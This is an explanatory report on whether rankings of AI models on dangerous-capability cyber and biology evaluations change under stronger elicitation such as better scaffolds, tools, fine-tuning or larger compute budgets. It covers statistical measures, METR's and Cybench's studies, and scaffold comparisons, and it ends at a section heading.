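# Rank reversals between AI models under stronger elicitation on cyber and biology tasks

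## Rankings, elicitation and what counts as a reversal

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or assisting work on a dangerous pathogen. AI developers run these tests on their own models, as do outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation. A model's score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the evaluator's work to get a good performance out of it. A model that fails a task after one short prompt may solve it once it has a command line, a longer time limit or a few more tries.

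Elicitation takes money and staff time, and there are many models, so evaluators often run a quick version of the test on all of them, rank them by score and begin the thorough work with the top model. But stronger elicitation raises some models' scores more than others', so a different model may come first in the thorough test.

### Why evaluators rank first

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes this kind of triage in three tiers of testing. The light tier uses automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. AISI lists its drawbacks as including low accuracy and low confidence that the results show the most a model can do. If the light tests suggest a relevant jump over the previous best model, staff move to the standard tier, where they tailor the elicitation to the model by hand and bring in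 some expert probing. These tests take another one to two weeks. The elevated tier can take several weeks and adds full red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model, and sometimes trials with human participants.

AISI called the tiers a work in progress. It also left open how far a result from one tier can substitute for a result from a higher one, which is roughly the question of rank reversals. AISI also selected which systems to test. In its first year it concentrated on those it expected to match or beat the state of the art, with training compute as one possible guide, and it acknowledged that this could miss others that pose risks. A network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union takes a similar view in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It considers automated tests useful for screening and lists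 as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice.

A thorough test mainly adds skilled labour. In its example guidelines, METR (2024) asks evaluators to run the model on a development set of tasks, find the main causes of failure, fix what they can and repeat until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the top five. They then run the separate test set. Afterwards, someone reads every run that fell short of the best score and records why it failed. They distinguish real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point, from spurious ones that are weak evidence about ability, such as when the software cut off the task instructions or the model refused. Evaluators fix the spurious failures and rerun the task, or count it as solved. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested experimentally.

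Compute for a single run on a short cyber task is fairly cheap, but testing a model takes many runs. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) cost around $10, and the most expensive cost under $60. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed cyber data that include five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the model must find a hidden string in a test system. At $10 a run, testing one model in one set-up would cost about $3,500, and every further set-up would cost the same again. Biology testing can be far slower, because the most realistic tests need people and laboratories. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a wet-lab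 trial with 153 participants, and nobody runs a trial like that for every model on the market.

### Default and elicited rankings

A default ranking is the order of models by score in a quick run, which uses a standard prompt, one attempt at each task, and a standard scaffold or none. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act in steps. An elicited ranking is the order of the same models by score on the same tasks after stronger elicitation. A model's elicitation gain is its elicited score minus its default score.

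Evaluators have four main ways to strengthen elicitation, and better prompts usually accompany all of them.

- **Scaffolds.** A better scaffold might summarise earlier work when the model's working memory fills up, or make the model check an answer before submitting it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also lists set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work.
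- **Tools.** These include a command line, a Python interpreter and access to the internet.
- **Fine-tuning.** The evaluator trains the model further, for example on questions and answers from the field of the test.
- **More compute or more attempts.** The evaluator raises the token budget, which is the total text a model may read and write in one attempt, or allows several attempts and either counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds (pass@n) or submits the one that a selector picks (best-of-n).

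Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI must make this effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and its examples cover all four routes.

Evaluators can produce an elicited ranking by giving every model the same improved scaffold and the same larger budget, or by tuning the set-up to each model separately and comparing the best results. NAAIMES accepts either approach, depending on the purpose, and notes that a model's performance with a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. McFadyen and colleagues want comparisons between model generations to use matched budgets. For dangerous capabilities, each model's best performance is arguably what evaluators should measure, since a determined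 attacker would also tune the set-up. But a ranking based on separate tuning also depends on how many hours staff spent on each model, and those hours are hard to equalise.

### When the order changes

Suppose model A leads model B by *d* percentage points in the default ranking. Write *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub> for their elicitation gains. A's lead after elicitation is *d* + *g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub>, so B overtakes only if

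*g*<sub>B</sub> − *g*<sub>A</sub> > *d*.

A pair of models that meets this condition is a rank reversal. If a new scaffold adds 30 points to both models, every score in the quick run was 30 points too low, but the order was right. Unequal gains can also preserve the order. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models gained more than older ones from the same extra compute, which widens the gap where the newer model already leads. The order reverses only if the trailing model's gain exceeds the leader's by more than the original lead. A scaffold that suits one model may also lower another's score, so B can overtake the leader without improving.

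Here is an example with four models and invented scores.

| Model | Default score | Elicitation gain | Elicited score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | +8 | 48% |
| B | 34% | +17 | 51% |
| C | 25% | +10 | 35% |
| D | 12% | +12 | 24% |

A leads B by 6 points in the quick run, but B gains 9 points more than A and finishes 3 points ahead. C and D keep their order because D starts 13 points behind and gains only 2 points more than C. All four models improve by 8 to 17 points, and one of the six pairs changes order.

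### Measuring how far two rankings agree

With more than a handful of models, it helps to summarize the agreement between two rankings in a single number, usually Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that are in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* models. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for a complete reversal, and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

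If there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs keep their order and 25% reverse. That 75% is only 25 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance, which corresponds to a tau of 0. In the invented example, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and 83% of pairs keep their order.

The evaluator in that example would still have started with the wrong model. Tau weights all pairs equally, while someone deciding what to test next cares mostly about the top of the list. Two other measures are more relevant to that decision. The first is whether the leader changes, and the second is whether the eventual leader was on the shortlist, the few models the evaluator can test thoroughly. In the example the leader changes, but a shortlist of two would have included B, so thorough testing would have corrected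 the mistake after some delay.

Tau can give a very different result from these two measures. Nine models make 36 pairs. If the third-placed model rises to first after elicitation and the others keep their relative order, only two pairs reverse and tau is 0.89, but an evaluator who tests only the top two from the quick ranking misses the most capable model. If instead the top two keep their places and the order of the other seven is reversed, 21 pairs reverse and tau falls to −0.17, but the shortlist of two is still correct. A published tau is therefore modest evidence about whether a quick ranking would have picked the right model, and it helps to know which model led each ranking as well.

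### How many tasks it takes to separate two models

All of this treats the scores as exact, and they are estimates from a limited number of tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *N* independent tasks, the standard error of that share (roughly, the typical size of the error that comes from chance) is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges evaluators to report this figure beside every score and to treat a test's tasks as a sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks.

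Suppose A would solve 20% of that pool and B 25%. On 100 tasks, the standard errors are 4.0 and 4.3 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 5.9 points, which is larger than the 5-point difference. A would score higher than B by chance in about one quick run in five.

To detect the difference reliably, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

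(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 tasks.

Miller recommends a cheaper route. When both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, and because models tend to find the same tasks hard, much of the noise cancels. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls to about 550. Repeated attempts help too, up to a point. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats do little after that, because the remaining noise comes from which questions happened to be in the test. (An evaluator who cares only about those exact tasks can ignore that part.)

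Many test sets for hazardous skills have far fewer than 550 tasks. A score of 20% on one pass through 71 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 29%. The uncertainty is greater when tasks come in families, because a model that solves one task will probably solve others in the same family. Miller found that allowing for this could triple the standard error on some tests. Careful elicitation also leaves fewer tasks for the final score. NAAIMES suggests as a rule of thumb that evaluators tune on 70 to 80% of the items and keep the rest for scoring. With 71 tasks, that leaves 14 to 21 and gives a standard error of around 10 points.

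Some apparent reversals are just noise. Two equally capable models will swap places from one run to the next about half the time, even with no change in elicitation. A reversal depends on the difference between the two models' gains, which is calculated from four measured scores. On 100 tasks, the standard error of that difference is 8 to 10 points if the errors are independent and the scores lie between 20% and 50%. A 3-point win like B's in the invented example would be too small to establish a reversal on a test of that size.

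### METR's 2024 study

Researchers knew before 2024 that a model's score could rise a good deal after training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a review by the research institute Epoch AI, had found that some enhancements improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at under 1% of the cost. In March 2024, METR measured the gap between default and elicited scores directly by running a series of progressively stronger agents on one fixed set of tasks.

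The set had 195 tasks in 12 families, mostly coding, system administration and question answering. METR started with the raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a simple scaffold, then substituted OpenAI's later releases of the same model, then improved the scaffold in stages. The final agent had extra tools and generated eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The raw model solved 5% of tasks. OpenAI's post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, raised that to 30% with the scaffold unchanged, and METR's improvements raised it to 38%.

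Those last 8 points were not statistically significant, as the formula above suggests. At a 30% success rate, 195 tasks give a standard error of 3.3 points, or a margin of about 6 points either way. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's performance dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It also found that two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model.

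OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best agent. An evaluator who compared one model before such training with another after it could easily have ranked two generations in the wrong order. The study was not designed to look for reversals, and it covered only two model families from one developer. METR did most of its tuning on GPT-4 and largely reused the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the gap between them. Only two of the 195 tasks were cybersecurity exercises, and no task family was devoted to biology.

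METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. But two years later, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

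## Three views on whether a default ranking can be trusted

Evaluators agree that better elicitation raises scores, but they disagree about how it affects the ranking of models. Some think a default ranking is good enough to decide which model to test first. Others think it is misleading, because a set-up that gets the best performance from one model may do little for another. A third group would rank models only after adapting them all to the task to the same degree.

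A formula that government evaluators already use makes the disagreement more exact. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, compares models with item response theory, a method from research on exams. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), CAISI (2026) took the probability that model *i* solves task *j* to be

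*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>),

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability, δ<sub>j</sub> is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model with a higher θ has a better chance at every task.

The formula has no term for the set-up, because CAISI tries to hold that constant. Suppose a new set-up adds an amount *s* to every model's ability and a further amount γ<sub>i</sub> to model *i* alone. The condition for B to overtake A then becomes

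γ<sub>B</sub> − γ<sub>A</sub> > θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>.

The shared part, *s*, cancels when the models are compared, though it can make their gains look very uneven. If all tasks are equally hard and a new scaffold adds 1 to each model's ability, a model at 80% rises to 92% and a model at 50% rises to 73%. The weaker model gains almost twice as many points but still trails by more than 18.

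People who trust default rankings expect the γ terms to be small compared with the gaps in θ, while their critics expect them to be large. Advocates of equal adaptation doubt that a default run measures the right θ, because some developers have trained their models on tasks much like the test.

### The case for starting with the default leader

Few people explicitly defend default rankings, so the case for them comes mostly from what evaluators do and why they say they do it.

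The case for trusting a default ranking starts from the finding that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It found that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores, with positive weights, accounted for about half of the variation between models. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. On this view, if a model's rank mostly carries over from a mathematics test to a coding test, it should be even more likely to carry over from a cyber test to the same test with a better scaffold.

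The gaps between generations of models are also large. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which is a 14-fold difference in odds. To put DeepSeek's model ahead, a new set-up would have to multiply that model's odds by more than 14 times as much as it multiplied GPT-5.5's. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reported a large gap. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached the most severe outcome on none of 41 exploit-development tasks, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. The hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of tests, so the two institutes estimated K3's overall cyber ability from that one benchmark. The estimate has a wider margin of error as a result, but the benchmark was enough to place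 K3 behind the strongest models.

Ranking models by training compute takes even less work. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators use compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to scrutinise, because it tracks capability, is easy to calculate and is available before any testing. They call it a crude proxy for risk and want capability evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs. They also accept that improvements after training can raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, the range found in Epoch AI's review. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2024, so those improvements equalled 14 to 26 months of growth. At that rate, elicitation could reorder models from neighbouring generations but would be unlikely to reorder models three years apart.

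Defenders of a uniform set-up also argue that it is fairer. CAISI ran its agentic tests in the standard agent that comes with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, and fixed the token budgets "to ensure comparability". It chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about level with American models two months older, and on CAISI's suite it was about eight months behind. The choice of tests explains that difference better than elicitation does, but an evaluator who can choose a different set-up for each model also has some influence over which one ranks first.

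AISI followed a similar policy in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models that were candidates for the lead with closed models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI did not tune its setup for individual models and acknowledged that this probably understated the open models' best performance slightly. But when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. This is about the most direct support for this view, although it covers only two open models and one kind of elicitation.

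Testing many models in several set-ups is also expensive. A single run on AISI's 32-step cyber range, a simulated company network, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, ten runs on each of 20 models in four set-ups would cost $68,000, before any staff time. In biology, developers save the thorough tests for the models that seem to matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the company ran only automated biology tests, with no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because the model "does not push the capability frontier". The automated tests did include some elicitation. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model and a helpful-only version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score. A framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the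 same two stages for both domains, starting with public benchmarks and then moving to costlier tests, such as laboratory trials.

This argument is strongest for models released years apart, but an evaluator deciding what to test first is rarely choosing between such models. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks are higher because old and new models rank the same way on almost any benchmark, and that benchmarks may well rank models released close together differently. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini by only 51 points. A set-up that improved the smaller model's odds of success by a third more than DeepSeek's would close that gap, and the two models' margins of error already overlap.

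General ability is also a less reliable guide to the order of the top models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 71% on capture-the-flag tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 66%, a difference that could be chance. On exploit development, Mythos Preview led by 57% to 41%, a difference too large to be chance. These results show that one number per model cannot settle which of two leaders is more dangerous, though they are not a rank reversal in the sense used here, because the test changed rather than the elicitation. CAISI fits a separate ability scale for cyber, which suggests that it recognizes the problem.

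Epoch AI is unsure what its general factor means. Models may have one deep ability that lifts every score, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. The data also showed a second, weaker factor, which was high for models, such as Claude, that were relatively stronger at agentic tasks than at advanced mathematics. Epoch took this as slight evidence for separate abilities. If the abilities are separate, a developer that put extra work into cyber skills could have a model that ranks much higher on cyber tasks than it does overall.

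### The case that the set-up picks the winner

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues argue that a scaffold may help one model a lot and make another worse, whereas most advances in AI help nearly every model about equally. They compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs agents under more than one scaffold. The ranking changed substantially with the scaffold on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks, but stayed largely the same on SciCode, a scientific coding test. None of the benchmarks measures hazardous skills.

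The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold makes a model write Python code for every action, even a web search, which probably puts models with little practice at working that way at a disadvantage. Developers can also train a model inside their own scaffold and adjust the two together, as Anthropic could with Claude and its coding tool, Claude Code. Gundlach and his co-authors cannot show from their data that this has produced an advantage, though Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the tests. If it has, the fairness argument for a uniform set-up is much weaker, because the same agent would suit some models better than others.

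CAISI's own work includes a small example of how elicitation can change a ranking. It ran the mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A drop of that size would have moved GLM-5.2 from second to last among the five models CAISI listed on one of the three tests, and from third to last on another. The models all scored close to 100%, so small changes could easily reorder them. But the only change here was to the prompt, which is the easiest kind of elicitation.

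Gundlach and colleagues recommend running every model under several scaffolds and taking its best result if the evaluator wants to know the most it can do. If the evaluator instead wants to know how models will perform in ordinary use, they recommend testing every model with the scaffold that people will actually use.

Taking the best of several results biases the score upward. If three scaffolds are equally good for a model and their errors are independent, the highest of the three scores will on average be about 0.85 standard errors too high. On 100 tasks with a true score of 30%, that is nearly 4 points. The bias has little effect on the ranking if every model gets the same number of tries, but it favors a model that staff ran in three set-ups over one they ran in a single set-up. Choosing the scaffold on a separate development set removes the bias.

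McFadyen and colleagues at AISI want evaluators to match compute budgets between model generations and to report a curve of how each model's score rises with the tokens it uses, over a wide range. They think both ends of the curve matter for safety, because the high end shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve and the low end shows what someone with little money could do.

No single ranking of two models is correct at every token budget if their scores cross as the budget grows. Suppose model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains 2 points from every tenfold increase in the budget, while model B starts at 30% and gains 8 points. The gap closes by 6 points per tenfold increase, so B passes A at about 46 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would see A ahead by 4 points and have no reason to doubt that ranking, unless the report showed how fast each model's score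 was rising with the budget.

McFadyen and her co-authors keep one simple scaffold for every model and vary the budget, which preserves the uniform set-up that CAISI values. They accept that a shared framework makes results comparable but may not draw out everything a model can do. Gundlach and his co-authors would instead give up the shared scaffold whenever the goal is to measure maximum capability.

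### The case for ranking after equal adaptation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) argue in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that developers train on different and often secret mixtures of data, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one on a benchmark because its training happened to include more material like the test. Similarly, if only one of two students has practised on past papers, their exam marks are a better guide to who is more prepared today than to who would do better after a month of study. The researchers propose fine-tuning every model on the same examples from the benchmark before scoring it, and they call what this measures the model's potential.

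When they did this with 61 models, the rankings from different benchmarks agreed much better than before, and a single factor came to explain most of the variation in scores. This gives some support to the view that models have one general ability, but it weakens the case for the default ranking, which proponents of that view wanted to defend. A quick run may be a poor way to measure the ability, even though the ability may well be general.

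Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models in their default state is the right way to learn how they perform on release. Which test to use therefore depends on who might misuse the model. A person who types questions into a chatbot gets the released model, while a criminal group with an open-weight model can retrain it first.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that a cyber risk assessment must assume the second kind of user. Improvement is attractive in this field because attackers can usually tell when an attempt has succeeded, so they can try many times and keep what worked, and because a success can earn enough to cover the cost of computing. They list five things an adversary can do without outside help: make more attempts, allow longer attempts, let the model rewrite its own prompts, train it on its own successes,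 and let it redesign its workflow. They say evaluators should fix a compute budget and measure how much each of these raises the score. In their experiments, a small budget raised the score considerably, but they used only one core model, so the results cannot show whether models would change rank.

This approach has some legal backing. Wei and his co-authors point out that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications of their models. The European code of practice, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers.

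Equal fine-tuning and an equal budget are different standards that could produce different rankings. Zhang and his co-authors give every model the same fine-tuning. Wei and his co-authors propose a rule under which an attacker spends a fixed sum on whatever helps most, which might be retraining for one model and repeated attempts for another. The second standard is closer to how attackers behave, but it takes much more work because the evaluator has to search for the best use of the budget for every model.

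Both standards have practical limits. Zhang and his co-authors needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, more than most tests of hazardous skills can set aside for training, and they tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Outside evaluators can rarely retrain a closed model, and attackers usually can't either. It might therefore be reasonable to rank open models after fine-tuning and closed ones after better scaffolding only, but a list that mixes the two no longer compares models on equal terms. The argument from easy checking also fits biology less well than cyber. It is immediately clear whether a program ran, but many biological answers need an expert or a laboratory to check them, which makes it harder for a model to learn from its own successes.

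### The disputed questions

The three views make different predictions on five points.

1. Do gains differ enough between models to change the order? Everyone accepts that gains are unequal. Those who trust default rankings expect the differences to be smaller than the gaps between the models an evaluator is choosing from, and Gundlach and his co-authors expect them often to be larger. The best test is to run the same models on the same tasks under several scaffolds.

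2. Does extra compute widen the existing gaps or reverse them? If the models that lead at a small budget also make the best use of a large one, a cheap run gets the order right and only understates the distances. If a slow starter can overtake, the ranking is valid only for the budget that produced it.

3. Does fine-tuning settle the order or scramble it? Agreement between benchmarks after training, which Zhang and his co-authors found, is not the same as agreement between the rankings before and after training on one benchmark. An evaluator with a single cyber test needs to know about the second.

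4. Are the observed reversals real? Some will be chance, as the error calculations for small test sets suggest. Others may come from a faulty scorer or from refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's short cyber tasks, and AISI had to repeat the attempts to get a result. With one attempt per task, those refusals would have counted as failures and lowered the model's rank for reasons unrelated to its skill.

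5. How much does a wrong order cost? If the evaluator will test all the leading models within a few weeks, the cost is a short delay. It is much higher when the ranking decides whether a model gets thorough testing at all. Anthropic skipped its most expensive biology tests for Sonnet 5 on the strength of a judgement about relative capability. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European code lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and comparable benchmark scores are part of the proof. A model whose default score understated its ability could pass through that exemption without anyone testing it properly.

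## Scaffolds and tools in cyber tests

A study can show that a scaffold reverses a ranking only if it runs at least two models on the same tasks in at least two scaffolds. The few cyber studies that do this found some changes in ranking, mostly between models whose scores were already close, and most of these studies used too few tasks to rule out chance. Some of the best evidence that a scaffold can suit one model more than another comes from tests of general computer work.

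### Cybench in 2024

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) ran eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. It then ran two of the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four scaffolds. In the standard one, structured bash, the model wrote a reflection, a plan and a thought before each command. The action-only scaffold dropped those notes. Another gave the model a pseudoterminal, an interactive session that keeps its state between commands, and the last added web search. Each model made three attempts at each task, and the best one counted.

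They also ran every scaffold in a guided mode, which leads the model through a series of questions about the intermediate steps.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Action-only | 15.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

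Secondary accounts of the paper correctly report that Claude rose from 17.5% to 20% with a pseudoterminal or web search, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to between 10% and 15%. This isn't a rank reversal, because the two models tied in the standard scaffold. In an earlier round with one attempt per task, which is closer to a default ranking, Claude already led 17.5% to 12.5%. An evaluator who relied on that round would have started with the model that also did best with the richer tools.

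The guided scores do contain a reversal. GPT-4o led by 5 points in structured bash, and Claude led by 7.5 points with a pseudoterminal.

With 40 tasks, though, each task is worth 2.5 points, and a score of 17.5% has a standard error of about 6 points. Claude's unguided score rose by only one task. In the guided runs, GPT-4o went from two tasks ahead of Claude to three behind. Claude's gain exceeded GPT-4o's by 12.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 13 points if the errors are independent. Comparing the models task by task would probably reduce the standard error, but the reversal would still reflect a net change of only five tasks.

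Zhang, Perry and their co-authors suggested that the extra tools may have let a model do more but also complicated the task, which could help one model and hold back another. In more recent studies, researchers read through the models' attempts and found more specific causes.

### Why a scaffold can help one model and hurt another

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds on three tests of general computer work, then compared attempts by the same model at the same task in different scaffolds. The models were good at repairing their own mistakes, and they started the response to the failure themselves in 180 of 192 sampled failures. The important difference between scaffolds was usually whether they passed a failure back to the model in a form it could use.

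Some models have trouble with a particular tool format. Kimi K3 often called a file-editing tool without supplying the text to insert. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, ends a run when a model keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept repeating that faulty call. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. In one case Kimi had finished designing a solution, but it repeated the call four times and the run ended before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. The rule therefore hurt Kimi's results much more than those of the other models, which it barely affected.

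Time limits matter in a similar way. PI, a minimal scaffold, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most of its commands in PI, and it scored higher in PI than in any other scaffold on two of the three tests.

Long output is another source of differences, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text in its context. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenHands relied on reading whole files into the context, while the other scaffolds searched for the relevant lines. Reading whole files fills the context sooner and leaves less room to explore. This would presumably hurt a model that writes at length more than a concise one.

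Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a reply hits the maximum length. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen, another of the four scaffolds, prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen did this in 100 runs, 48 of which went on to score above zero. This feature can help only models that reach the maximum length.

Training may explain some of these habits, since developers can train models inside their own scaffolds. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe Polar, a method for training models by reinforcement learning inside existing scaffolds. Training with Polar raised one model's score by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer, but by 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex. The model could probably already use Qwen Code well, which left much more room for improvement in Codex.

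Models don't always do best in their developer's scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models do best there ("harness" is another word for scaffold). But in the comparison by Li, Zhou and their co-authors, Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Anthropic's Claude Code on two tests and was 8 points better in OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex, its developer's scaffold. An evaluator who wants each model's best performance needs to test it in other scaffolds too.

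### Rankings of general-purpose agents

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard typically runs models in a general-purpose scaffold and in a second one designed for the test. Gundlach and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings. On GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, tau was 0.17. About 58% of pairs of models kept their order, little better than chance, and no model kept its rank. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, tau was negative between the rankings from a purpose-built scaffold and from Claude Code. On SciCode, the order was largely preserved.

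Gundlach and his co-authors don't report how many models each comparison covers. The GAIA comparison covers fewer than the full 18 because some models ran in only one scaffold. The Claude Code runs they describe on CORE-Bench all used Claude models, so the negative result probably comes from a handful of models from one developer.

With so few models, tau is imprecise. If two rankings of 18 models were unrelated, tau would have a standard error of about 0.17, and more with fewer models. The GAIA result is therefore compatible with no agreement or with a moderate tau of about 0.5. GAIA and CORE-Bench also seem to be the worst cases. Gundlach and his co-authors stress the reordering in their main discussion, but in their appendix they describe most pairs of scaffolds as preserving the ranking moderately well.

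Scores can change by a large amount without changing the models' ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes results from the same leaderboard on a small coding test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a specialised scaffold and 34% with the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower with the general scaffold, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points.

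Li, Zhou and colleagues ran all five models in all four scaffolds, which makes their comparison easier to interpret. These are the models' scores on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
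| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

Claude leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. This 38-point swing has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal is less certain, because Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which is smaller than its standard error. GPT-6 Astra may actually be the better model in all four scaffolds.

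The ranking is mostly stable across scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra is always in the top two, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always come fourth and fifth. Between OpenHands and PI, two of the ten model pairs reverse (tau = 0.6), and both reversals involve Claude.

Across all three tests and four scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra came first in 10 of 12 combinations, and both exceptions were in OpenHands. On TUA-Bench, a test of general terminal use, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude by 7 points in PI. But when each model uses its best scaffold, including its developer's own, Claude leads with 68.9%, in Claude Code, to GPT-6 Astra's 66.4%. That 2.5-point margin on 120 tasks could easily be chance.

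It is still unclear whether strong or weak models depend more on the scaffold. Li, Zhou and their co-authors found weaker models more sensitive to it in Harness-Bench, which covers ten models and seven scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered study of five models in three scaffolds, found that the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. One model's scores differed by as much as 28 points between scaffolds. On the harder questions, a scaffold that coordinates several agents also beat a simple one for the Anthropic models but not for other developers' models, so the developer may matter as much as the model's strength. Better scaffolds will tend to widen existing leads if strong models gain more from them, but will shrink those leads and make reversals more common if weak models do.

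### Cyber tests with several models

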